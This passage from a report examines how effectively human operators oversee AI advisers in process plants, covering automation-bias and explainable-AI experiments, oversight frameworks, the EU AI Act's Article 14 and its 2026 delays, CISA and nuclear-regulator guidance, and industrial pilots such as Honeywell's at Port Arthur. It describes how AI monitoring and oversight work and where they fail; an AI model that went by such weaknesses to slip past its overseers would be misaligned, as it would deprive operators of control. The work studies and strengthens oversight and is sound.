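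When people receive advice may also matter. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, by Rieger and Manzey, found that time pressure made decisions worse, and that the aid reduced this effect only if its advice came after people had made their own assessment. Even then, people and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. In a plant, asking operators for their own diagnosis first would keep them looking at the evidence, but it would also use up some of the time the advice is meant to save.

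### Explanations on the inspection line

If people follow wrong advice because they cannot see the reasoning behind it, explanations should help. The best evidence for this from industry is an experiment by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. Workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, inspected images of circuit boards and approved or rejected each one. The analysis covers 48 workers who each judged 200 images, 28 of which showed defective boards, for a total of 9,600 decisions.

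All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. They randomly assigned workers to see either a plain score or a score with a heatmap, which coloured the area where the AI had found something abnormal.

They measured balanced accuracy, which gives defective and faultless boards equal weight:

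Balanced accuracy = (share of defective boards rejected + share of faultless boards approved) / 2

| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Typical time per image | 5.01 seconds | 4.88 seconds |

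The heatmap improved workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (plausible range 3.3 to 12.0) without slowing them down. The AI alone reached 95.6%. Workers who saw only the AI's score did worse than if they had always followed its advice, while most workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

The heatmap helped mainly by making workers less likely to overrule the AI when it was right, although the percentages give the impression that it mainly helped them catch the AI's mistakes. The AI's published accuracy implies that it made about five mistakes in 200 images. Workers with heatmaps caught, on average, roughly half a mistake more than workers with the plain score. They also wrongly overruled the AI about 3 times each, compared with about 13 times for workers with the plain score. This reduction in disuse is valuable in a factory, but it is different from protecting workers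 from wrong advice.

The task also suited explanations unusually well. A heatmap shows the worker where to look, and comparing that spot with the reference picture takes a second or two. If the component is there, the AI is wrong. An operator who gets an explanation for falling tank pressure has no reference picture to check it against, and the explanation may be based on the same faulty instrument readings the operator sees.

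Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those who saw only its score. The difference is small, this AI also made only about five mistakes, and the researchers do not report whether the difference was significant. Still, the result shows that an explanation can improve average performance without helping people catch the AI's errors. One possible reason is that a shadow on an X-ray is harder to dismiss than a component that is plainly in its place.

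In *Augmented intelligence*, a World Economic Forum article, Senoner and Feuerriegel call explainability the missing ingredient for AI adoption in manufacturing. The factory result supports some of this enthusiasm, and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. But Senoner now heads EthonAI, an industrial AI company. The article describes a semiconductor factory where explanations of quality problems helped engineers design experiments to confirm the causes, after which quality losses fell by more than half. These engineers had time to test each explanation against the real process, which a board operator does not have during an upset. The article does not compare them with engineers who had the same AI without explanations.

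### Why explanations often fail

Heatmaps have a mixed record in other studies. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 studies, found that they can improve performance but often have no effect or even make it worse. They helped less often when people had to judge the image, as quality inspectors do, than when they had to judge the AI. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, who simulated inspection in a chocolate factory, also point to studies in which people followed false explanations. A heatmap on the wrong part of a board could draw attention away from the real defect.

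Stein describes a randomised study that tested whether explanations protect people from bad AI advice. Clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI improved their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not significant. The clinicians did not face the usual time pressure of clinical work, so lack of time cannot fully explain these results.

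Explanations seem to be better at persuading people to accept good advice than at helping them reject bad advice. Greater acceptance of good advice would be a real benefit in process plants, where operators may misread, misuse or ignore recommendations they cannot understand, as ITEA's *EXPLAIN Guidebook*, written for these industries, warns. But an explanation generated by the same model from the same data will often repeat the model's mistake. If a drifting sensor gives the model a false reading, the explanation will cite that reading as evidence. To catch the error, an operator needs information the model did not use, such as the reading from a second gauge, and a good explanation would direct them to it.

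Reading time limits how useful an explanation can be in an emergency. Workers could take in the factory heatmaps at a glance, but a paragraph takes longer. At Toledo, an alarm arrived about every 14 seconds on average, so an operator who spent 30 seconds reading one explanation would have received about two more alarms before finishing. Shorter explanations fit the time available but leave out details that could expose a mistake.

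### Transparency in nuclear operation

Nuclear researchers usually discuss this subject as transparency, meaning how much a system shows the operator about what it is doing, why, and how certain its output is. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (2020) that engineers in some other fields use the word to mean almost the opposite. In computer networks, for example, a system is transparent if it works so smoothly that the user does not notice it. A company that orders "transparent automation" could therefore get software that hides its activity.

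Skraaning and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers intentionally designed an automatic flight-control function to work unseen. Hidden automation frees people's attention while it works, but they have little chance of recognising when it fails.

The evidence that showing operators more information improves performance is uneven. Skraaning and Jamieson reported benefits in *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019). The 2020 report gives a much less favorable assessment of experiments on the most ambitious transparency model, which the US military developed for people who supervise computer agents. The model has three levels that correspond roughly to Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

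In those experiments, greater transparency only sometimes improved performance as predicted. Its effects on workload were mostly weak, and those on awareness were small or absent. Trust occasionally rose convincingly, but higher trust is a benefit only if the system is trustworthy. Skraaning and colleagues also found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different interfaces, so the experiments did not all test the same thing. We can infer little from the results about whether transparency would help a nuclear crew reject a wrong diagnosis, because the tasks were military and an average across a whole task can hide what happened in the few moments when the automation was wrong.

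### Language-model assistants

There is even less evidence about language models in industrial operation. Stein notes that nuclear regulators have hardly begun to use AI to review safety documents on a large scale, so there is little direct experience of automation bias even in that slower work. Stein worries that reviewers will get used to a tool that is nearly always right and gradually stop reading the documents it summarises.

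Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have started to include people in their evaluations of language models. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for testing these models, from data preparation to monitoring after deployment. The framework pairs automatic tests with checks by experts or users at each step. One example is MIRACLE, a small language model that finds and summarises documents from the US nuclear regulator. Evaluations of MIRACLE have included user trust as well as automatic measures of accuracy.

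Trust ratings can't show whether people catch a language model's errors, since trust and checking did not always go together even in the life-support experiments. A language model also makes checking harder in one respect. The wrong diagnosis in those experiments was a short label that participants could compare with two to four readings. A chatbot's answer may contain nine correct statements and a wrong one that reads just as smoothly. GPT-4's confident but muddled account of a healthy thermocouple at Argonne is a small example.

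Researchers could measure reliance on wrong advice by planting a false statement in a few of an assistant's answers during otherwise normal work. For a document assistant such as MIRACLE, they could record how many users open the cited page and how many then notice that it contradicts the answer. A control-room assistant would need the same test in a simulator.

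## What effective oversight requires

Oversight is effective if the operator can notice that the system is wrong and act in time to prevent harm. An operator who can catch a planted error has the ability that oversight depends on. Companies and regulators often use weaker descriptions, such as "human in the loop", which can apply even when the operator has no realistic chance of catching an error.

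An operator might be alone at the console of a formaldehyde plant at four in the morning when the AI adviser reports that falling pressure could make the methanol tank implode and recommends shutting down the plant. The operator has two minutes to accept or reject the recommendation.

| Description | What it establishes | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The decision passes through a person | Any way for that person to tell whether the pressure is really falling |
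| Approval | The operator pressed "accept" | Any check before pressing it |
| Accountability | The operator must explain the decision afterwards | The means to make a better one |
| Final authority | Nobody on site may overrule the operator | The time and information to use that authority well |

All four conditions could be true of an operator who accepts a recommendation within three seconds. A company can confirm them from job descriptions and click logs, but to know whether the oversight is effective, it has to know what the operator would have done if the recommendation had been wrong.

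### Four conditions and two minutes

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It argues that people can do this reliably only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, each of which comes in degrees.

Causal power means being able to change the outcome. For the night-shift operator, both the accept and reject buttons must affect what happens. If the shutdown starts automatically when the two minutes run out, an operator who is busy on the radio has accepted it by default. If a supervisor always restarts the shutdown after a rejection, the reject button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. An operator who expects an unpleasant meeting after rejecting the advice still has a real option, though an unattractive one. Neither button can prevent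 the harm if the plant takes five minutes to shut down and the tank will implode in three.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. If pressure in a tank seems to be falling, the operator needs to know whether it really is and which mistake would be worse, but not why it is falling. Suppose, with invented timings, that reading the recommendation takes 15 seconds, finding the second pressure gauge on another screen takes 30, and having a field operator read the gauge on the tank takes 90. An operator with less than the total of 135 seconds has to leave something out. Putting the second gauge next to the recommendation would cut the total to about 105 seconds, while a long explanation of the adviser's reasoning would increase it. The operator also has to take in what the gauges show. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and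 colleagues, most of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it.

Self-control means being able to decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The company controls much of this because it sets the rota and decides what else the operator does overnight. Acting quickly is compatible with self-control, and Sterz and colleagues say that someone who hits a stop button just before a robot injures a worker has it. The two-minute limit therefore mainly threatens the operator's knowledge.

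Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. The operator is also responsible for production, and the two duties can conflict. An operator whose last unnecessary shutdown lost the site a day's output may lean towards rejecting a recommendation to shut down. If the company requires a written report only after a rejection, they may lean towards accepting it. Accountability can make people more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it can also deter them from overriding a system when they would struggle to justify the override.

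Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and that a person who also has fitting intentions is effective. An operator who had no way to check the pressure is therefore not morally responsible for accepting a wrong recommendation, even if the company demands an explanation. If the operator could easily have checked but wanted to go home early, he or she is responsible but not effective. Several people can be responsible at once, including the managers who decided that two minutes was enough. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating this as a legal definition.

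The conditions Sterz and colleagues set out can help identify what is wrong with an oversight arrangement, but they cannot certify that it works, because Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient" for the operator. Using the conditions also risks the circularity that Dekker found in explanations based on situation awareness, since an investigator can always conclude from a missed error that the operator's epistemic access was insufficient. To avoid this, the company has to test beforehand whether operators can tell a real fall in pressure from a faulty sensor within two minutes.

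### When the software removes the choices

If operators choose badly under pressure, a designer could have the software disable actions it classifies as unsafe. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. The study analysed answers from 274 people, recruited online, who each oversaw a simulated delivery drone on ten flights.

Each flight was a 40-second video with readings such as altitude, battery level and wind speed. After 30 seconds, a signal warned of a critical situation, such as a broken camera or an obstacle ahead. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, the software left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest.

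On each of the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the software never greyed it out. People with only one selectable action therefore just had to click it to be right. They made more correct decisions than the other groups, and did so faster. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six selectable actions.

Removing bad options might help much more, even with more than one option left, if the adviser removed the most tempting mistakes. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the wrong actions left selectable were the ones people had chosen most often in a previous study. Participants with two options therefore had to choose between the right action and the most tempting wrong one. The paper's estimates imply that they were right only about half the time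 on the first flight, about what guessing would achieve.

On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. People with one option felt significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six options, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. People with one option also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. According to the abstract, judgements about the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

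Faas and colleagues argue that restricting an overseer's choices can make the process safer but can also remove the responsibility that was a reason for having an overseer. In their experiment, accuracy clearly improved only when overseers had no choice left, and they ask whether the law should require a human in such an arrangement. They are more optimistic about partial restrictions, because people with two options felt as responsible as those with six. They conclude that designers can remove ineffective options as long as they leave a meaningful choice.

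The tenth flight is weak support for that conclusion because nobody had a meaningful choice on it. People with two or more options felt more responsible for a crash that none of their options would have prevented. Their sense of responsibility apparently depended on having several options, whether or not any of them worked. Faas and colleagues worry that designers will be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, and based on their data, these would probably make people feel responsible. A company therefore cannot use operators' sense of responsibility as evidence that they can change the outcome.

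The safety benefit of disabling options depends on the software being right. If an adviser with a drifting pressure sensor greys out the correct nitrogen flow, an operator who knows better can no longer select it. The experiment could not measure this loss. Participants rejected all the options on fewer than 2% of flights, but rejection never saved the drone, so we cannot tell how often they would have rejected the options if doing so could have helped. Plants already use interlocks to block some dangerous actions, such as opening one valve while another is open. Engineers can check such fixed rules in advance, but not a judgement that an adviser makes afresh in each situation. This is a good reason to disable only actions that would be wrong in every situation.

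Removing the choice also affected how people felt about the work. In the 2024 paper by Faas and colleagues, people with one option had a lower task load than those with four or six, but felt less autonomous. The one-option group's rating of how meaningful the task was fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale between the first and last flights, while the other groups' ratings hardly changed. Among people with a real choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. Autonomy may have improved their decisions, but participants learned after each flight whether they had saved the drone, and success could have made them feel more in control.

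The participants worked for about 40 minutes, with no real drone and no colleagues. A night-shift operator who has spent two years approving the only available option might feel far less responsible than they did, or might have learned to resent the adviser and look for its mistakes.

### Oversight as a job

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with four groups of three people, who had all marked student work in computer science or psychology. They had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had already marked two exercises with 41 answers each, which left about 15 seconds per answer.

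Most participants started marking everything again by hand and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that this saved no work and that they could not finish. Many reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One participant, who concentrated on students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, had a more positive experience than the others.

When the groups designed their own interfaces, they wanted a clear description of their role, a way to see how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with other people. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers so that nobody would feel obliged to mark each one. This makes sense for exams, where mistakes can be corrected later. But when an AI recommends a shutdown, leaving out the accept button would mean treating the operator's silence as consent.

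Some participants wanted to start with the answers in which the AI had the least confidence, because those most needed human review. In a process plant, it would be risky to direct attention by confidence alone, since the AI may still be very confident when a drifting sensor has led it to a wrong answer. Operators would do better to look first at cases where independent instruments disagree, however confident the AI is.

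Faas and colleagues combined the workshop results with a theory of work design to produce twelve considerations for designers, including variety, feedback and a tolerable workload. A study of twelve people marking exams is weak evidence about industrial control rooms. But their first reaction was to redo the whole job, which is probably common, and an operator with two minutes does not have time for that. An oversight role needs a specific instruction, such as "compare the two pressure gauges before you answer", because "check the AI" could mean anything from a glance to a complete new diagnosis.

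### Oversight by people with more time

Some errors that people can't catch in two minutes are easy to catch in a week. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) proposes a framework that distributes oversight between people who work at different speeds. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers.

In real-time oversight, somebody watches individual outputs and can override them, as the night-shift operator does. In systemic oversight, engineers look at many outputs together and may retrain the system or redesign the task. They might discover, for example, that the adviser recommends needless shutdowns whenever the weather turns cold. In compliance oversight, somebody checks that the company meets its legal and contractual duties and can order changes. These roles depend on one another. An operator can reject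 a bad recommendation, but the system may repeat it if nobody reads the log.

The Toledo refinery illustrates why the slower work matters. The drum's two level instruments disagreed in 2019. Anyone who investigated would have had years to find out why, while the board operator on the day of the fire had only seconds between alarms.

For each kind of oversight, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the right information is available, whether people notice it and whether they interpret it correctly. At the methanol tank, the second gauge might be missing from the screen, the operator might overlook it among the alarms, or the operator might see it and assume it is the faulty one. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and a better display would do little for an operator who trusts the wrong instrument. Gaube and colleagues then ask whether the person is able to intervene and whether the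 circumstances allow it.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is the right aim, but a company cannot measure it by counting accidents. A plant whose AI system is nearly always right could go ten years without an accident even if its operators never checked the system's recommendations. To measure what the operators contribute, the company would need to know how many wrong recommendations they received and how many they caught.

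The framework includes a template for documenting who oversees what, which its developers tested on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they usefully found that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. However, a company could fill in the template perfectly and still have operators who miss most of the adviser's errors. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test whether oversight meets legal requirements, because the criteria are hard to turn into measurements.

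### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate to the circumstances, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
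- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must also give these people the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

This corresponds fairly well to the conditions Sterz and colleagues propose, except for fitting intentions, which the Act hardly addresses. They also note that the list covers the system's output but not its input. That gap matters at the methanol tank, where the adviser's reasoning may be sound but its pressure reading wrong.

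Only some industrial systems fall under Article 14. The list of high-risk uses in the Act's 2024 text includes AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An adviser that protects a power grid could therefore qualify. Being dangerous is not enough to put a refinery or formaldehyde plant on that list, so an adviser there would have to qualify in some other way.

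In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the Act's reach and postponed its main duties. The law firm Cooley summarises the changes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance do not automatically count as high-risk if their failure would not endanger health or safety. For AI in machinery, most of the Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly. The European Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for such AI to the separate Machinery Regulation.

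The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products as a safety component, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The first delay happened mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. Cooley also describes an exemption for systems already on the market, which lasts until their design changes significantly. An advisory system for grid operators that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting Article 14.

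The requirements listed in Article 14 do not include showing that operators catch errors. A provider could supply a manual, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button without anyone testing whether an operator can recognise a drifting sensor within two minutes. The life-support experiments suggest that the warning alone would do little.

The Act may nevertheless require such evidence. It requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and Sterz and colleagues read this as a minimum standard that the listed measures must meet. If they are right, a court could ask a company how it knows that its oversight works. The standards bodies could settle this sooner by including a test with planted errors in the technical standards, and the delay gives them time to do so.

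### Guidance for operational technology

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). CISA, the American agency, led the work with its Australian counterpart. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, including a plant's distributed control system. The guidance is voluntary and much closer to an operator's daily work than Article 14 is.

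The agencies treat cognitive load as a risk in itself. They warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further human error, and they advise companies to compare the number of false alarms with true ones. They also warn that operators who depend on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. They suggest that training include checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors or the operator's own senses.

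The agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments because they can invent plausible falsehoods. But it is hard to say when a model is making the decision. If a language model recommends a shutdown and the operator has no time to check, the operator formally decides, but the plant shuts down because the model recommended it. To follow the guidance, a company would have to keep language models out of that situation or give the operator an independent way to check the recommendation.

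CISA and its partners recommend keeping a human in the loop and list better detection of AI errors as one benefit. Better detection depends on conditions that having a human in the loop does not create by itself. They also caution that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they want systems that can fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

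They recommend that companies test the AI and its effects on the plant, first on test equipment and then under more realistic conditions, and keep checking its accuracy after installation. A worked example on predicting failures in an industrial generator sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. None of these targets measures whether the maintenance staff can spot a wrong prediction. The company could easily add a target for this by inserting a few false predictions during a trial and counting how many the staff question.

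### The nuclear regulators' exercise

Nuclear regulators have started to work out what they would want to see before anyone uses AI to monitor a reactor. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs RegLab, a project in which regulators, plant operators and technology companies examine a hypothetical proposal together. The NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes a two-day workshop in Toronto in October 2025, with about 30 participants and organisations from seven countries.

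The hypothetical AI in the exercise monitored many sensors in real time and looked for abnormal behaviour. The participants also worked with a mock safety case, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), which reported the publication of the results in April. The exercise did not test a real system or control-room crew.

OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises the conclusions of the project's participants. They thought an AI system could detect faults earlier and improve safety margins. They wanted it to justify its output in a way that people could measure and audit, but agreed that explanations alone are not enough where safety is at stake. Plants would still need defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that the failure of one alone would not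 cause an accident. The participants also wanted good evidence about the quality of the data behind the AI.

This position is sound and fits the evidence that explanations do little to help people reject wrong advice. An independent shutdown system protects the plant even if the AI and the operator make the same mistake. But defence in depth works less well if the layers depend on one another. An operator who relies on the AI's warnings to notice trouble does not provide a second layer of protection when those warnings fail.

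The imaginary system was supposed to find faults early and to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. The second aim deserves more suspicion. A plant nearer its limits has less margin when something goes wrong, so an operator may have less time to notice that the AI has missed a fault. The company would be trading some of the safety the AI provides for extra output, and making oversight harder.

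RegLab was an exercise, so it is not binding. Its recommendations for future work include standards for verifying AI, clearer limits on where plants may use it, and better training for the people who work with it. The agency's summary does not list a test of whether those people catch the AI's errors. Nuclear regulators are well placed to design one, since licensed crews already train in full-scope simulators.

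### Overseeing a system that is better than its overseer

Companies often install AI because it makes fewer mistakes than people. Sterz and colleagues report that critics of oversight requirements find it odd to then put the same people in charge of catching its mistakes. Bainbridge raised much the same problem about process computers in 1983.

An operator who is worse than the AI system on average can still catch some of its errors, particularly with information the system lacks. For example, the operator may know that technicians replaced the pressure sensor yesterday. Effective oversight depends on how many errors the operator catches and how much good advice the operator rejects.

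In a hypothetical example, 2 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and the operator catches one of them. If accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a correct one are equally harmful, oversight helps as long as the operator rejects fewer than about 1 in 98 of the correct recommendations. Even an operator who would diagnose far fewer faults alone than the adviser does could stay below that rate by rejecting its advice only on strong evidence.

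Wrongly accepting a recommendation and wrongly rejecting one rarely cost the same. Accepting an unnecessary shutdown loses some production, while rejecting a necessary one may destroy the tank. If the wrong rejection costs 20 times as much, oversight helps only if the operator rejects fewer than about 1 in 2,000 correct recommendations. Hardly any operator could guarantee that during a night shift. It would probably be better to make recommended shutdowns automatic and let the operator start one when the system hasn't recommended it, so that the operator guards against missed shutdowns, the more dangerous error.

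Software can also refer only some decisions to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which software produces a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the software acts alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people and software together were more accurate when people could choose only from the set. The probability is guaranteed only if new cases resemble those used to calibrate the software, so the method would give little protection if a sensor started to drift in a new way.

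The objection about blame is harder to answer. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can become symbolic, with individual overseers made scapegoats for failures that designers or companies caused. This could easily happen to the night-shift operator. The log would show that the operator accepted the recommendation, and it would be easy to forget that the operator had only two minutes and one unreliable gauge to judge it by.

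According to Sterz and colleagues, someone without epistemic access is not morally responsible, so blaming this operator would be a mistake. The managers who set the time limit could have changed it, and they are responsible if they knew what it meant for the operator. This answers the philosophical objection well, but it may not help the operator at a disciplinary hearing. The operator may not even protest, since the people overseeing the drones felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented.

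Some critics therefore want evidence that people can oversee a particular system before any rule relies on them to do it. Sterz and colleagues think it would be premature to dismiss human oversight altogether, and cite studies in which people caught automated errors. The two positions are compatible. A company could test its own operators on the two-minute decision in a simulator, on a night shift, with a false pressure reading in some runs. If most of them accepted the wrong recommendation, the company would know before an accident that it needed a different safeguard, and would have a record showing that the fault lay in the oversight arrangement.

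## What deployed systems show about oversight

No company appears to have published a test of whether its operators catch errors in an AI system's advice. The public evidence from working plants comes mostly from suppliers' announcements, engineers' talks and regulators' audits. One of the fullest accounts is of TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas.

### Twelve minutes' warning at Port Arthur

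The refinery's delayed coker heats heavy leftover oil until it cracks into lighter products and solid coke. One of its compressors runs on a steam turbine. If a boiler falters and the steam pressure dips, the compressor can trip, which shuts down the unit and sends gas to the flare. Operators can prevent this by load shedding (cutting off steam to less important equipment), but they often had too little time.

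In October 2024 TotalEnergies and Honeywell, a supplier of control systems, began a pilot of software called Experion Operations Assistant. It forecasts trouble and shows the forecast to operators, who decide what to do. Honeywell (2025) announced that the software had forecast five "potential events", on average 12 minutes before an alarm. All five were dips in steam pressure, according to Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), which reports a talk by the TotalEnergies engineer Frederic Robert. The target was 10 to 15 minutes' warning, and Robert said the warning let operators shed load and keep the compressor running.

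It is hard to tell whether 12 minutes is enough. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that people can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. Because 12 minutes is an average, some warnings may also have been much shorter. For example, five warnings of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 minutes would average 12, but two of them would be under ten. But Honeywell counted the minutes up to the alarm, so operators had some more time before the compressor tripped. Robert thought a warning of 15 to 25 minutes would be better.

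Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the refinery, reported later results in June 2026. The table draws on Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026).

| Part of the pilot | What it gives operators | Reported result | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam disturbances | Forecasts of pressure dips | Warnings 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before | Trial closed after a year |
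| Drum cycling | Forecasts of when to switch between the drums that collect coke | 75% accuracy | Dropped |
| Heater spalling | Forecasts of when to clear coke from the heater tubes | About 75% accuracy | Judged promising |
| Alarm guidance | Suggested responses, drawn from past alarms and plant diagrams | In-house experts approved guidance for over 300 instrument tags | Under extended evaluation |

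The drum and spalling models had about the same accuracy, but TotalEnergies dropped only the drum model, because switching drums also depends on conditions the model did not cover. Klein was more hopeful about the spalling model partly because its output closely matched operators' experience. That match makes the model easier to accept, but it doesn't show what operators would do if its output contradicted their experience. They would at least have time to investigate, since the heater goes about four weeks between cleanings, whereas operators have to judge a steam forecast in minutes.

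### What the pilot's figures leave out

Neither Honeywell nor TotalEnergies has published the number of false warnings or missed dips. The five successful forecasts could have come from a model that caught every dip with no false warnings, or from one that caught five dips out of fifteen and raised a hundred false warnings.

Klein's accuracy figure for the steam model does not settle this. Control Global quotes him saying that accuracy "increased by 85%" after engineers gave the model more information, such as how fast the pressure was changing. If he meant a relative increase, the original accuracy can't have been above 54%, which is hard to reconcile with his calling it reasonable. Perhaps he meant that it rose to 85%. Even then, when the events being predicted are rare, accuracy can be high while most warnings are false.

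We also know little about what operators did with the time. Klein said they had acted on "at least two" alerts. They might have ignored the others, checked and dismissed them, or seen that no action was necessary. Robert's account of prevented shutdowns is plausible, but it includes no comparison with earlier years or with operators who had no forecast. As Klein pointed out, experienced operators can anticipate some alarms themselves.

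Acting on a warning can also make it hard to know whether the warning was correct. Suppose operators shed load after a warning and the steam pressure holds. The pressure record could look the same whether they prevented a dip or cut off steam unnecessarily because of a false forecast. To distinguish the two, an engineer would have to examine the boilers' condition at the time and estimate what would have happened without the load shedding.

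The alarm guidance is a better example of oversight, because experts checked it before operators saw it and presumably had more than a few minutes to do so. But a response that worked in the past may be wrong after somebody modifies the equipment. Klein said the guidance was most valuable to new operators and those still moving up to the console, who are also the least likely to recognise an outdated suggestion. The experts therefore need to recheck the guidance whenever the plant changes.

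### Other plants and factories

Other announcements contain even less about oversight. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026) reports that the Petromidia refinery achieved this reduction with Emerson's operations management software. Operators there probably have far fewer distractions, but the percentage does not show whether the refinery removed repeats, as Toledo could have done, or some alarms that mattered. The announcement also does not describe the software as AI.

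Some suppliers are already moving beyond software that only advises operators. In June 2026 Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition for the petrochemical company Borouge International. The headline of Hydrocarbon Processing's report gives the aim: *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). However, a product launch is not evidence of how operators and software perform together.

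A British university's study of factories, published in February 2026, combined a statistical model of 82 responses with 398 coded statements from surveys and interviews. AI analysis had a strong positive association with decision quality. Where information systems were fragmented, human expertise and data governance (a company's rules for managing its data) had negative associations with decision quality. Interviewees and survey respondents cited old machines, inconsistent definitions, lost records of what the data meant, and manual data handling.

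This does not show that experts make decisions worse, because factories with poor data may have to rely more heavily on experts, and the data may be what makes their decisions worse. Eighty-two responses are also few for a model with several interacting causes. The study is more useful as a warning about data integration, because software that combines inconsistent records can present a tidy but wrong assessment. It supports combining human judgement with AI, but an association between expertise and decision quality doesn't show who made the decisions, or who was right when an expert and the software disagreed.

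### What Norwegian inspectors found

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, has followed new digital technology across the industry. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who all work there, drew on audits and meetings since 2018. Most of the AI they encountered advised operators or engineers, but some drilling systems had started to control parts of the process directly, under human supervision.

Many developers and managers said these systems would be safe because a person would notice a problem and intervene. But the companies had not adequately assessed whether people could do this, including how heavy their workload would be and whether they would trust the system too much or too little. Operators' representatives sometimes joined projects late or mainly considered normal operation. Companies frequently left out safety delegates, who represent the workforce on safety. Johnsen and Park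 likewise say human factors are often an afterthought in oil and gas.

Lootz and colleagues also found that suppliers did not always tell buyers when they had changed or updated the software. An operator may learn over several months that an adviser is unreliable during start-up, for example, and check it more carefully then. After an unannounced update, the adviser might be reliable during start-up but wrong in another situation, so the operator would be checking at the wrong times.

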